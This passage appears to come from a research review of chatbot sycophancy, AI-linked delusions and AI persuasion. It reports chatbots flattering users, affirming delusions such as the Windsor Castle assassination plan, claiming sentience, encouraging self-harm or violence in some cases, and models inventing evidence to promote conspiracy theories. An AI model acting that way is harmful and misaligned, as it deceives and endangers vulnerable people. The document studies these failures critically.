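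She sometimes says the opposite, which limits the damage. When she says vaccines are safe, the bot reports a fact pointing to danger only if both facts do, which happens 16 percent of the time. At the start she says each thing equally often, so 40 percent of the bot's reports point to danger (the average of 64 and 16), the same as with an impartial bot. The reports tend to move her toward the truth until she is about 71 percent sure of the false view. Beyond that point, a bot that always flatters will tend to move her further from it.

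She passes that point once the facts for danger outnumber those for safety by three. Under these settings, about 15 percent of users would eventually become 99 percent sure of the false view. The truthful bot misleads far fewer users than the one that invents facts, which misleads half of them, but far more than an impartial bot.

### A user who expects flattery

The other remedy is to warn people. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows exactly how a flattering bot chooses its replies but not how often it flatters. She starts with an open mind about that rate and revises her beliefs about the vaccines and the bot after each reply.

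Forewarned users estimated reasonably well how much their bot flattered, and they rarely spiralled. But when the bot flattered between 10 and 50 percent of the time, spirals were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Above 50 percent, the flattery became easy to spot. When the researchers combined the remedies, a bot limited to true facts misled forewarned users more often than one that could invent them, probably because a biased choice among true facts is harder to detect.

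Flattery can work even on someone who fully understands it. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics about a prosecutor and a judge. Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without further evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor orders a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows exactly how the test works.

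But the judge is never wrong about the odds, and neither is the forewarned user. Someone who is rightly 99 percent sure is wrong once for every 99 times she is right. So a user who starts at even odds and understands her source can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the kinds of bot she thinks possible. The simulations are consistent with this limit. According to PPC Land, the scale on the chart for forewarned users runs only to 1.5 percent, while the scale for unsuspecting users runs to 60. Konigsberg found spirals in fewer than 0.2 percent of forewarned users' conversations.

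The paper's title therefore overstates its results. The "ideal Bayesian" who spirals half the time calculates perfectly, but from a false assumption about where her facts come from, as the gardener did. Without that assumption, nearly all of the danger disappears, at least for a perfect reasoner. Chandra and colleagues reply that small increases still matter at scale, and a tenth of a percentage point among a billion users would be a million people.

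A warning also doesn't replace the missing information. When the bot flatters most of the time, a user who has been warned learns to discount what it says, and her confidence stays near 50 percent. She avoids a delusion but still doesn't know whether to have the vaccine.

Real people are unlikely to discount flattery this well. In earlier studies that Chandra and colleagues review, some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery stopped taking it seriously, while others thought it harmless or even welcome.

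### Nobody else to ask

In every version of the simulation, the user hears about vaccines only from the bot, never from a doctor, a newspaper, or someone who has just had the injection.

In the model, hearing facts from another person could help offset the bot's influence. Suppose that after each of the bot's replies she also hears one fact from a friend who picks at random. When she is nearly sure that vaccines are dangerous, the truthful flatterer gives her on average 0.28 more facts for danger than for safety per round (0.64 − 0.36), while the friend gives her 0.20 more for safety (0.60 − 0.40). The balance still slightly favors danger, but two of the friend's facts per round would tip it toward safety. Even one raises the confidence above which she tends to drift toward certainty that vaccines are dangerous from 71 percent to about 92. The inventive bot is much harder to offset because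 it can support her belief in every round, so she would need more than five honest facts for each of its replies.

These calculations assume that the user gives her friend's facts as much weight as the bot's, and that the friend isn't also getting them from a chatbot. If she trusts the bot more than her friends, she would need more facts from them.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with equations borrowed from physics. In their model, the force that pushes a belief to extremes is the strength of the bot's flattery multiplied by the user's taste for it. Below a threshold, the user's scepticism pulls her back towards doubt, but above it her belief settles at one extreme or the other. If the threshold is 1, a bot with a flattery strength of 0.8 can't trap a user whose taste for flattery is 1, but it can trap one whose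 taste is 1.5. Strong enough genuine evidence from outside can dislodge a false belief, though this is harder when the bot picks true facts to suit the user.

They also suggest a test that the simulated user never tries. While still undecided, she could open several fresh conversations, lean slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest, and see whether the bot's evidence shifts to match. That would give her a rough idea of how often it agrees with false claims, which she needs to know to judge how much weight to give its agreement.

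In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) criticize earlier models, including their own, for leaving out other people. They linked 1,000 simulated users in a social network, where each user is drawn towards their neighbours' views. Because the neighbours were under the same pull, the whole network kept the false belief, and abandoned it only when the researchers gave some well-connected members the correct information and made them immune to their neighbours' opinions. This result depends heavily on the setup, because nobody else in the network can reliably find out the truth. The paper also describes an extension by Gallacher in which the bot flatters more when the user seems pleased, so spirals develop faster.

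Konigsberg added another person after the user's 50 rounds with the bot, a friend who talks with her for ten rounds and takes her to be an ordinary honest source. When the bot flattered 80 percent of the time, the friend ended up 9.8 percentage points less confident of the truth than when the bot was impartial. When the user was forewarned, the loss was still 9.4 points. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not the people she talks to, because her remaining bias sounds moderate and friends don't think to question it.

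That explanation goes beyond the simulation, in which the friend never questions anyone, however wild their views. More simply, the friend may have missed out on knowledge. A user in the comparison case has spent 50 rounds learning the truth and can pass it on. A forewarned user with a flattering bot has learned little, so she has little to pass on, and Konigsberg's measure counts that as contagion. The friend also cannot change the user's mind, because the user never listens.

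The model's assumption that users start out 50 percent sure matters if it is to explain outlandish beliefs. That starting point is plausible for someone with real doubts about a vaccine, but not for someone who wonders whether they have overturned modern physics. A person who gives that idea one chance in a thousand needs 29 more facts for it than against it to become 99 percent sure, compared with twelve for someone who starts at 50 percent. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that spirals become rarer when users start out closer to the truth.

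The model also assumes that people voice each view in proportion to how likely they think it is. Its user would mention an idea they give a one-in-a-thousand chance about once in a thousand messages, so the bot would almost never get the chance to support it. Real people may bring up an idea every evening for a month because it excites them. If the bot invents support each time, and the user takes each reply for an impartial report, 29 messages are enough to convince them.

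Researchers could replace such assumptions with measurements. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) presents a statistical model that uses the messages in a conversation to estimate how much each party's endorsement of a false belief makes the other more likely to endorse it, and how long that effect lasts. The model also estimates how much each party keeps repeating itself, a tendency the simulated user lacks because she draws her opinion afresh in every round.

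## How do some long chatbot conversations end in delusion?

A few real people have come close to the position of the simulated user who could ask only a bot, because they withdrew from others or hid the belief that most needed checking. Psychiatrists call a belief a *delusion* if it stays fixed despite any evidence against it. *Psychosis* is a loss of contact with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations. Journalists call the chatbot cases "AI psychosis", but Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without presuming a diagnosis.

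### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer met 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) describes Chail's conversations with the chatbot Sarai. On 5 December, Chail told Sarai he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 13 December, he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and Sarai replied that it didn't think so. On 22 December, he asked whether he could act earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him. According to the NZ Herald, Sarai also answered "I'm impressed" when he said he was an assassin, and "That's very wise" when he named his target.

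Chail told his family he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. He wrote in his journal that he had lied to nearly everyone except Sarai. Before the day itself, he seems to have told Sarai about the plan but no human, so nobody who might have objected had the chance.

Osler calls this a *distributed delusion*, a false belief that a person and a chatbot sustain between them. Otto's imaginary museum came from his chatbot, but Chail brought his own false beliefs and Sarai's replies built on them. Osler speculates that Sarai also helped turn belief into action. Psychiatrists have long noticed that people often don't act on their delusions. Eugen Bleuler wrote that none of his patients who believed they were generals ever tried to behave like one. Perhaps Sarai's replies made Chail's private world feel shared, and therefore like something to act on.

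The court record gives that idea little support. Chail joined Replika on 2 December, after he had formed his plan and become psychotic. He had bought the crossbow on 9 November, and months earlier he had applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. Hilliard found that he had conceived the plan before he became psychotic, and that the psychosis began in September at the earliest.

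Two of the psychiatrists who gave evidence disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but both thought the support of the chatbot, Sarai, might have encouraged him. Sarai had agreed that the two of them would be united after death, and Chail told one of the psychiatrists that this was quite a big motive.

Sarai also seems to have helped stop Chail. On 11 December, when he said he would probably die, Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer, and walked up to the officer. The judge accepted that this was why Chail abandoned the plan, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, beginning in a psychiatric hospital.

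### People with no known history of illness

Chail had seen and heard imaginary figures since childhood, but Eugene Torres had no history of mental illness when he began discussing with ChatGPT the idea that the world is a computer simulation. Osler writes that Torres came to believe he was trapped in an illusion, and that he and the chatbot built an increasingly elaborate account of what lay behind it.

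*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026), a medical report, describes a similar case in more detail. A man in his twenties started using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice about self-development and deeply personal matters. Within eight weeks he had severe *mania*, a state of abnormally high energy and mood that can include delusions. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently confirmed this, and he wrote to several politicians about it.

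He voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where doctors found no drug use or physical illness and gave him sedatives against his will. The delusions faded after he went home. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

Østergaard concludes that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. The case is suggestive, but bipolar disorder often begins in a person's twenties, sometimes with no family history. People entering mania also sleep less, talk more and take up grand projects, so his heavy use of ChatGPT could have been partly an early symptom. The case would be stronger evidence if someone who knew him confirmed that he was well during the first weeks.

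Other reports have the same difficulty. Nautilus describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that her dead brother had left a digital version of himself for her to unlock. "You're not crazy," ChatGPT told her. "You're at the edge of something." She had no history of psychosis, but that doesn't rule out other mental illness. Jim, a Grok user whose story the Pulitzer Center tells, had also never been psychotic or manic before, but there was already a good deal of chaos in his life.

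### A loop in four steps

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that such cases arise from a feedback loop between the user's biases and the chatbot's habits. They argue that neither explains the cases alone. Suppose a man walks into the office kitchen and two colleagues stop talking.

1. He suspects they were talking about him. People tend to favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and people with psychosis are also prone to draw confident conclusions from very little evidence.
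2. He tells a chatbot that his colleagues are plotting against him. Its training has made it inclined to agree, so it replies that he is right to trust his instincts.
3. Both messages are now part of the conversation, and the chatbot bases each new reply on everything above it. After fifty such exchanges, the text reads like the story of a man with treacherous colleagues, and the chatbot continues the story.
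4. He skips Friday drinks, where someone might have mentioned that the two were planning a surprise party. The chatbot never rejects him, so he talks to it more, and the next day he brings it a stronger suspicion.

In the third step, the chatbot becomes a worse adviser as the conversation goes on, whereas the bot in the simulated delusional spiral flattered at a fixed rate. A safety test that stops after a few messages could miss this change.

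To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played a chatbot. They gave the simulated users different degrees of paranoia and the chatbot one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Over ten turns about a worrying event at work, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence that a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user, but only weak evidence that a paranoid chatbot makes a person more paranoid, because a language model played the person.

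Real conversations, by contrast, show what people wrote but not what caused it. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as "the chatbot claims to have feelings", and had a Gemini model apply them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model matched the majority of human raters 77.9 percent of the time.

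By this method, 15.5 percent of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to turn romantic.

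In one place the paper says that more than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in another it says more than 80 percent. Both figures include replies that only summarise what the user said, which good therapists also do. The lack of a comparison group is a more serious problem. The researchers left out logs that showed no delusions and didn't collect any from heavy users who stayed well, so they can't tell which features of these conversations are unusual.

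The chatbots' replies in crises are alarming even without a comparison. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot encouraged or enabled self-harm in about a tenth of those cases. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. Most of the paper reports that the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases, but one passage gives the figure as 17 percent.

Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew, so these rates may not hold for newer models. About 12 percent were with GPT-5, and the researchers found sycophancy and delusions in those chats too.

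### Separating the partners

*Folie à deux* is a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the classic form, someone who is already ill draws in a second person, usually a close relative who lives with them and sees few other people. Psychiatrists separate the two as part of the treatment, and the second person often gives up the belief, though separation isn't always enough. The person who was ill first usually needs further treatment.

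If a chatbot is the partner, the effect of separation should depend on whether the delusion began with the user. A healthy user whom the chatbot had led into a delusion would resemble the relative, and might recover soon after they stopped using it. Separation would help less if the user had brought the delusion to the chatbot, because that user would resemble the person who was ill first.

Chail fits the second description. After his arrest he was in custody and then in hospital, presumably without the app, but he still reported Sarai's presence in February. The presence disappeared only after he began antipsychotic medication in March. Østergaard's patient is harder to classify, because he received hospital care and sedatives as well as a change of surroundings.

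Users can also easily undo a separation. Opening a new conversation should remove the accumulated text on which the third step of the loop depends, but Moore and colleagues describe participants who devised rituals and coded messages to bring "their" chatbot back. One participant asked the chatbot to describe its own personality, then pasted the description into a series of new conversations. Memory features that carry details from old chats into new ones may have a similar effect even when the user doesn't try to bring the chatbot back.

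### How often does it happen?

Nobody has a reliable count of people who became delusional while using a chatbot. The Human Line Project, a support group organised by Etienne Brisson, has collected stories from 22 countries. They include 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests, according to a March 2026 Guardian article quoted by Irish Tech News (2026). These are people's own accounts, and they can't show how common such experiences are because nobody knows how many other people have had them without contacting the group.

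Clinicians' reports have a similar limit, because a doctor can record chatbot use only if the patient mentions it or the doctor asks. More than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences, mostly negative, to The New York Times, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026). A review of psychiatrists' case notes by Olsen and colleagues found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them.

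OpenAI estimated from ChatGPT conversations that around half a million people a week show signs of psychosis or mania, or about 0.06 percent of its more than 800 million weekly users. The AI Incident Database describes these as signs of "AI psychosis".

The estimate doesn't show what made these people ill. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, so 800 million people who resembled the general population would include about 2.7 million with the condition. All of the half million could have been ill even if they had never used a chatbot. Even so, the estimate implies that many people who may be losing touch with reality are discussing it with a chatbot, so the quality of its replies matters whether or not it caused the illness.

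*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and academic partners, looked at the replies as well. It used Claude models to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed less relevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest from none to severe for *reality distortion potential*, the risk that a conversation would leave the user with false beliefs.

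The model rated 0.076 percent of the conversations severe, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, it found signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as the user having acted on a false belief. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would be severe at the first rate.

In one group of severe conversations, users asked whether they were crazy, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of organised stalking, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". A reply could also count as severe because it contained made-up information, so the 0.076 percent rate of severe cases is not a rate of delusions. Among moderate and severe cases together, agreeing with the user was a more common problem than inventing facts.

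The study counts conversations, so one troubled person who opens a hundred chats can be counted a hundred times. A delusion that develops over months of separate chats could also look mild in each of them.

Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate in the ratings can distort the count. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but by that measure, rating a "moderate" conversation "severe" counts as agreement. If the model wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 1,000 as severe, it would produce about 100 false alarms per 100,000 conversations, more than the 76 it flagged. Such mistakes are common in the chat logs from affected users, where human readers confirmed only 82 of the 133 messages that Gemini had flagged for violent thoughts. Other errors make the count too low. The screening step lost about a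 tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot.

In the same study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Similarly, people in the sycophancy experiments preferred replies that agreed with them.

### Cause, accelerant or subject matter

Some delusions would probably have developed anyway, and the chatbot only gave them a subject. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. A classic 1919 paper described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires attached to the bed. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist, told the Pulitzer Center that people have long had delusions about machines, but that now the delusions are happening *with* the machines. Unlike an imaginary machine, a chatbot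 can add to a delusion through its replies.

Keith Sakata, a San Francisco psychiatrist who has treated 12 patients hospitalised with what the AI Incident Database calls AI-induced psychosis, thinks chatbots help to maintain delusions. He says the technology might not introduce the delusion, but it treats what the person says as true and reflects it back. His colleague Joseph Pierre says in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* that serious cases are rare and more likely in people with existing problems, but can occur in people without them. In a typical case, the user spends hours at a time with a chatbot, often neglecting company, sleep and even food.

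Lack of sleep could matter as much as the chatbot's agreement with the user. It can bring on mania in some people, so a chatbot might contribute to an episode by keeping someone up until five in the morning. In that case, making the chatbot less flattering would help only if people also found it easier to stop talking to it.

Hospital records could help separate these explanations. If chatbots only supply the subject matter of delusions, the number of people having a first episode of psychosis should stay the same while the themes of their delusions change. If chatbots bring forward illnesses that were coming anyway, first episodes should become more common for a while and happen at younger ages. If chatbots cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well, the number of first episodes should rise and stay higher.

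One early clue supports the last of these. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) mention emerging evidence that people in many of the reported cases are older than is usual for a first episode of psychosis. But reported cases are a poor sample. Only four of the 19 people in the chat-log study gave any personal details, and those four, aged 30 to 55, had volunteered.

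A developer could test the role of agreement directly by giving a less agreeable model to a randomly chosen half of its users and comparing how often signs of psychosis appeared in each half. At OpenAI's estimated rate, a million users in each half would include about 625 with such signs in a given week, enough to detect a reduction of a fifth. The comparison would miss harm from lost sleep if both groups stayed up equally late.

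For now, there is much better evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions than that they start them. The logs contain many replies that endorse or elaborate on false beliefs, but the claim that chatbots make healthy people ill rests mainly on individual cases, such as those of Torres and Østergaard's patient.

### The visible end of something wider?

Pollak and colleagues regard the clinical cases as the extreme of a continuous range, where a wider change first becomes obvious. They think many people are becoming less sure what counts as a mind or a trustworthy source, and are finding it easier to entertain claims that once seemed implausible. Osler gives a more everyday example in her interview with Nautilus. She would like to think of herself as kind and empathic, and her chatbot will confirm it, although people who know her might disagree.

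One objection is that a delusion may differ in kind from an ordinary mistake. Someone who is too sure he was right to skip a wedding can usually still listen to his sister's side and change his mind, which a deluded person typically can't do. Severe mania also affects sleep, speech and judgement in ways that flattery about a family quarrel does not. Pollak and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that the wider change is not psychosis and may not be a single phenomenon.

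The continuum describes how conversations go wrong more convincingly than it describes illness. Experiments have shown that agreement makes ordinary people surer of themselves, and the same process could contribute to a delusion, but it doesn't follow that more agreement would eventually make most people delusional. Anthropic's scale from none to severe can't settle this, because it grades conversations, and those grades would exist even if the users fell into two separate groups. Researchers would need to follow many heavy users over time to see whether their beliefs change gradually or whether most stay much as they were while a few change suddenly.

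## Can talking with AI correct false beliefs?

A chatbot that argues with its user can weaken a false belief in under ten minutes. Many psychologists had doubted that facts could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, because they thought people held such theories to satisfy a need, such as certainty or control over their lives. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the counterevidence was too general. For example, someone who thinks the 2020 American election was stolen may have in mind a particular video that a leaflet on election security won't mention.

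### Three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo

Their experiments included 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers instructed to argue against the theory and respond to that person's evidence. The rest talked to the model about a neutral topic. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

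Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the comparison group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, roughly a fifth of participants' initial belief. In the first experiment, the effect had not faded ten days or two months later. About 14 percent of participants dropped out before the follow-up, but if all of them had returned to their old beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

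Belief fell by a fifth, but most believers still believed. In the first experiment, only 27.4 percent of those who debated the chatbot ended below the midpoint of the scale. The debates had less effect on the people a debunker would most like to reach. The effect was only about 6 points among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, and it was also smaller among people with little trust in AI or in institutions.

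Later experiments, including those described earlier that labelled the chatbot as an AI or a human, have mostly found smaller effects. A chatbot also has less information to draw on when an event is only days old. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran one experiment within 11 days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and another about a week after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking with the chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points in both. A third group only read a list of the known facts, and the results imply that this lowered belief by about one point.

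Almost nobody knew anything about Trump's attacker at the time, so the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often urged patience and asked people what would change their minds.

It is less clear that such a conversation protects people against the next conspiracy theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police found a gunman hiding on his property. People who had debated the chatbot were less likely than other participants to think that the truth about this second incident would stay hidden. But after the Kirk experiment, the researchers ran a similar test that they had planned in advance, and the main comparison showed no effect on belief in theories about a church shooting in Michigan.

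### The same method in reverse

One American thought it about 49 percent likely that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o argued for the idea and made up evidence for it, and the person's confidence rose to 99 percent. A second conversation, in which the model rebutted its own false claims, lowered that confidence to 10 percent.

This person took part in a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The researchers asked 3,996 people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then instructed a chatbot to argue for or against it. The instructions allowed the chatbot to lie in all but one of the versions below. The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

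| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the chatbot was little more persuasive when it argued for the truth. With the first model, however, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour. But people who heard the case for the theory thought the arguments were stronger and said they had learned more than people who heard the case against it. They had no way to check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation, and it is hard to tell invented facts from real ones by how they sound.

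Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two thirds. In roughly 15 percent of those conversations, the model never really argued for the theory and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it still found accurate facts that misleadingly supported the theory. This is fairly similar to how the simulated bot misled people by choosing among true facts.

A fourth recent model, GPT-5.2, followed the instruction to promote the theory only 21 percent of the time. People assigned to hear GPT-5.2 argue for their theory ended up believing it 14 points less. Evidently OpenAI, unlike the other developers, had made its model hard to use in this way. An AI fact-checker rated as false 41 percent of Claude's claims in favour of the theories, 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. All four models now have successors, which may behave differently.

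Two results are more encouraging. When the researchers revealed the deception and had the model correct its false claims, belief in the theory fell below its starting level. But that correction was immediate and addressed every false claim, and someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get one like it. People were also reluctant to repeat what they had come to believe. After a conversation against the theory, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation in favour, it rose by at most 9 points, and that rise was too uncertain to be reliable. Nobody published these posts, but it makes sense that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

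### What does the persuading

In December 2025, two large studies of politics pointed to the same explanation for these findings, that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying a lot of facts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them using one of eight strategies.

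AI models told simply to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and those told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Human campaigners favour moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, but both did worse than the simple instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have helped too.

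Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points on average. The information included the person's original opinion, their reasons for it and, in some versions, details such as age and party. This small gain seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, which Costello and his co-authors designed around tailored rebuttals. But perhaps the tailoring that matters is answering the argument someone has just typed, which any chatbot can do without knowing their age.

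A conversation with GPT-4o was also 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that neither interaction nor targeting clearly beat a generic message. The British study is much larger, so it is better evidence on whether the difference exists. It doesn't show why conversation was more persuasive, because nine minutes of conversation can include far more facts than 200 words.

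When the models gave more facts, they also made more mistakes. Overall, 81 percent of their claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to concentrate on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and only 62 percent were accurate, so a person heard nine or more wrong claims. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10 claims and 78 percent were accurate, so a person heard about two wrong ones.

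The mistakes don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told another model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. So the errors are probably a by-product of producing so many claims, and developers might be able to make a chatbot more accurate without making it much less persuasive.

The companion paper, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, studied elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and reached the same conclusion about how chatbots persuade, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. The effects were larger in Canada and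 Poland. The chatbots were less accurate when they argued for right-wing candidates.

In the British study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, whereas the drop in conspiracy belief had not measurably faded after two months. One possible reason is that people keep hearing the other side of a political argument, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landings may not hear much more about it.

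Experts disagree about how large these effects would be outside a survey. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the experiments probably underestimate the effect because real exposure is continuous. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that few people may choose to sit through a long, demanding conversation about politics. Their point seems stronger for a chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes, which people can simply close, while Quattrociocchi's is stronger for an assistant they already use every day for other things.

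### Asking instead of arguing

A chatbot can also weaken a belief without supplying facts. In *street epistemology*, a questioner asks people how they came to believe something and how reliable that method is, but doesn't debate the belief itself. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a test of a chatbot built on this idea. The chatbot asked people why they believed a conspiracy theory, then discussed their reservations about it. Two other groups wrote about their reasons or their reservations without a chatbot.

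Belief fell in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them, so the chatbot did no better than a writing exercise. It might still be useful if people would rather chat than write, but the experiment didn't test that.

The researchers also asked a fourth group to think about their reservations about more ordinary beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and these beliefs weakened by about as much. The main weakness of the method as a way to correct people is that asking "how sure are you?" lowers confidence whether or not the belief is true. A malicious chatbot could use the same question to make people doubt the evidence for vaccines.

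Some of the decline may not be due to reflection. The researchers chose people who had rated their belief from 6 to 9 out of 10, and people picked for high scores tend to score a little lower the next time, even if nothing happens in between. The method also had no detectable effect on the people most inclined to believe in conspiracies, or on those who said it was extremely important that their belief was accurate. The researchers suspect that this second group were really saying how sure they were of being right.

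A chatbot that argues against a belief has the advantage of facts that bear on whether the belief is true. One that asks questions instead can't mislead anyone with made-up evidence, and it may suit cases where the chatbot knows very little, such as a quarrel between sisters.

### Drew and Dr. Kerry

Chatbots also make mistakes that need correcting. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a friendly bot that talked about hobbies and favourite dishes before telling them something false, for instance that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, one group got a correction from Drew, one from a web page and one from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

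All three corrections worked about equally well, lowering belief by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. People trusted Drew more if it had corrected itself (5.59 out of 7) than if the web page (4.76) or Dr. Kerry (4.79) had corrected it. One person whom Dr. Kerry had corrected decided Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up a lie.

People who felt they had opened up more to Drew changed their minds more, but only when Drew did the correcting. The correlation was 0.38 in that group and around zero in the other two.

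If this holds up, it could matter for people who have grown attached to a companion app and distrust everyone else, since the app may be the only source they would still listen to. But each group started with only 40 people, and the reported statistics imply that about 34 per group entered the analysis. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Sen and Lee also measured closeness rather than assigning it, so people who open up easily may be more willing to change their minds when a chatbot asks them to.

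Drew also corrected itself only because the researchers had scripted the correction. An ordinary chatbot would first have to detect its mistake. The friendly manner that helps people accept a correction may also have made them more likely to believe the error in the first place.

### "@grok is this true?"

On the social network X, users who doubt a post can publicly ask the platform's chatbot, Grok, to check it by replying "@grok is this true?" Grok usually answers in the same thread within seconds. According to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, that question was the most common message sent to Grok in its first six months on the platform.

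Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied such requests made to Grok and Perplexity, a rival AI tool, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that the newer version of the study counts 1,555,275 such requests.

In that version, three professional fact-checkers also rated 188 of the posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3 percent). Because the fact-checkers disagreed so often, matching their level of agreement is weak evidence that Grok was right. In an earlier version of the study, based on 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers clearly less often than they agreed with one another, at 54.5 percent against 64.0.

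The two bots also contradict each other. They agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts both had rated, and on 13.6 percent one called the post true and the other false. Two friends who check the same post with different bots may therefore end up disagreeing more than before.

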